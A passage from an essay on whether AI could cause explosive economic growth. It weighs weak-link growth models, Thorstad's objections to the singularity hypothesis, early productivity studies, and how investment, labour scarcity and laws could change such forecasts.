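Automation proceeds at a constant pace, and growth stays below 30% for more than ninety years. The explosion comes at the end because the share of tasks left to people falls linearly to zero, as the reciprocal of a hyperbolically growing quantity does. If automation stopped with 5% of tasks left, output would end up 400 times higher, and growth from automation would then stop. In Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario, the paths with and without a permanent human share of tasks are indistinguishable for 75 years.

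The two sides also differ over σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while Erdil and Besiroglu consider a value of about 0.7 realistic for what people buy. If people still had to do 10% of tasks, fully automating the rest would raise output 27-fold with a σ of 0.3 and about 2,200-fold with a σ of 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu support higher values with studies of how easily machines replace labour across the whole economy. These studies partly capture the shift of tasks from people to machines, so they may overstate how easily one task can replace another.

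The speed of a rise matters as well as its size. A 27-fold rise averages 30% a year over 12.5 years, but only 4.5% a year over 75 years.

### Thorstad's objections

The singularity hypothesis is that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is a stronger claim than a prediction of explosive economic growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt it, though he grants that weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration.

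In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that claims about technology speeding up economic growth need strong evidence too, since cars and computers didn't speed up long-run growth. But they argue that AI is different because it could allow investment to readily increase labour, the one major input for which this isn't already possible. Their argument is a good reason to take faster economic growth seriously, but it gives much less support to the idea of intelligence far beyond the human level.

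Thorstad also argues that research gets harder. American drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Even a slow decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. The best reply is that gains also build up over many rounds, so harder problems don't rule out acceleration. Whether it happens depends on whether gains grow faster than difficulty, which has to be measured. For chips, gains grew much faster, while estimates for AI software fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration.

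Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is that speeding up nine tenths of an algorithm's parts can't make it more than ten times faster. But this limit applies only to a single round of improvement, because researchers who worked ten times faster would do a decade's work in a year and could put some of that work into speeding up the slow tenth. The objection is strongest where no one can shorten the slow part, as with some physical experiments.

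His fourth reason is physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers can't keep shrinking them for long. This is a serious obstacle for Moore's law but a smaller one for AI, because developers can also improve software and build more chips.

The last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. Circuits have 33 million times as many transistors as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad asked defenders of the hypothesis for a measure that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, published a year later, is one, though it measures the length of tasks rather than intelligence. Whether gains look linear or exponential also depends on the scale used, as with chess ratings. Thorstad is right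 that "orders of magnitude more intelligent" has no clear meaning without an agreed unit.

Thorstad also responds persuasively to some older arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers had supported steady self-improvement by citing Turing, whose design ability was somewhat greater than the average person's but led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of a field, when discoveries are easiest. Estimates based on decades of research data avoid that problem, even if their errors are large.

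### What the early data can show

AI has already changed the pace of some work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported in 2025 that an AI assistant helped about 5,000 customer-support agents solve roughly 15% more problems per hour. But in a METR experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up. Models have improved greatly since then, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic was that progress on well-defined tasks had about doubled.

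Such results are weak evidence about total output. If a task fills a fifth of someone's week and AI makes it 15% faster, the person gets less than 3% more done. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records up to 2024 and found no clear effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours. Their study covered early chatbots, so it isn't evidence about the agents of 2026.

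Forecasts of AI's economic effect differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and Aghion and Simon Bunel, who expect 0.7. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises Jones's essay, also forecasts a modest effect in the medium term, while accepting that AI will keep improving rapidly.

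Two years of national statistics aren't enough to distinguish between these forecasts. If productivity growth varies randomly by about one percentage point from year to year, detecting an extra 0.7 points with reasonable confidence would take about eight years, and detecting an extra 0.1 points would take about 400. A jump to 10% growth would be detectable almost at once.

Recent growth figures are harder to interpret because building a data centre adds to output immediately, whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. But companies may also spend years reorganising before the benefits appear, as factory owners did with electricity. Official figures also miss some free services, though the effect is probably small. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014.

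Fast growth arrives late in the weak-link models, so ordinary growth in 2026 is weak evidence against an explosion several decades later. A better early sign would be a fall in the number of essential tasks that still need people, especially if the remaining tasks were automated faster than the earlier ones.

### When people change the process

Chemists can predict when a gas will explode partly because its activation energy stays the same as the gas heats up. The corresponding numbers for an economy depend on people's decisions, which change as growth changes. Fertility changed in this way in the population equation, and several other numbers could change in a forecast of AI-driven growth.

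Growth also depends on the share of output that people invest. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, if investment fell from 20% of output to 10%, an AI worker would have to cost about $5,600 instead of $15,000 for growth to reach 30% a year. Expecting explosive growth could therefore delay it. Investors who expect high profits would have the opposite effect by building data centres before anyone needs them.

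Labour scarcity can also encourage companies to adopt new technology. After the United States restricted immigration, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices in the 1920s than a decade earlier. David and Wright think this helped electrification pay off, because factories had more reason to save labour and keep reliable workers. Weak links may shrink in the same way, because companies gain more from automating the remaining human tasks as those tasks become more expensive. Some tasks may not be automated because people want a person to do them, just as audiences still watch people play chess although computers have long beaten the best players.

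Laws can slow the spread of a technology or speed it up. Britain's Parliament created a national electricity board in 1926, and most of the grid was in place by 1933. British factories had started later than American ones, but by the end of the decade they used electric power to about the same extent, partly because they could copy methods that Americans had spent years working out. Electric power therefore spread at different speeds in the two countries, and a forecast for Britain based only on American history would have been poor.

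Technologies have often spread despite attempts to restrict them. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got machines and plans out of the country, and Parliament eventually abandoned the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI controls to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has limited the spread of weapons without stopping it. Controls on AI would also become harder to enforce as training got cheaper. But Erdil and Besiroglu think large and visible failures could frighten governments into acting.

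Jones argues that weak links make such failures more likely. They delay the benefits of AI because every link has to improve, while an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman only at programming might add little to output but still let someone hack the financial system. A growth model fitted to the years before such an attack would not account for the laws that governments passed after it.
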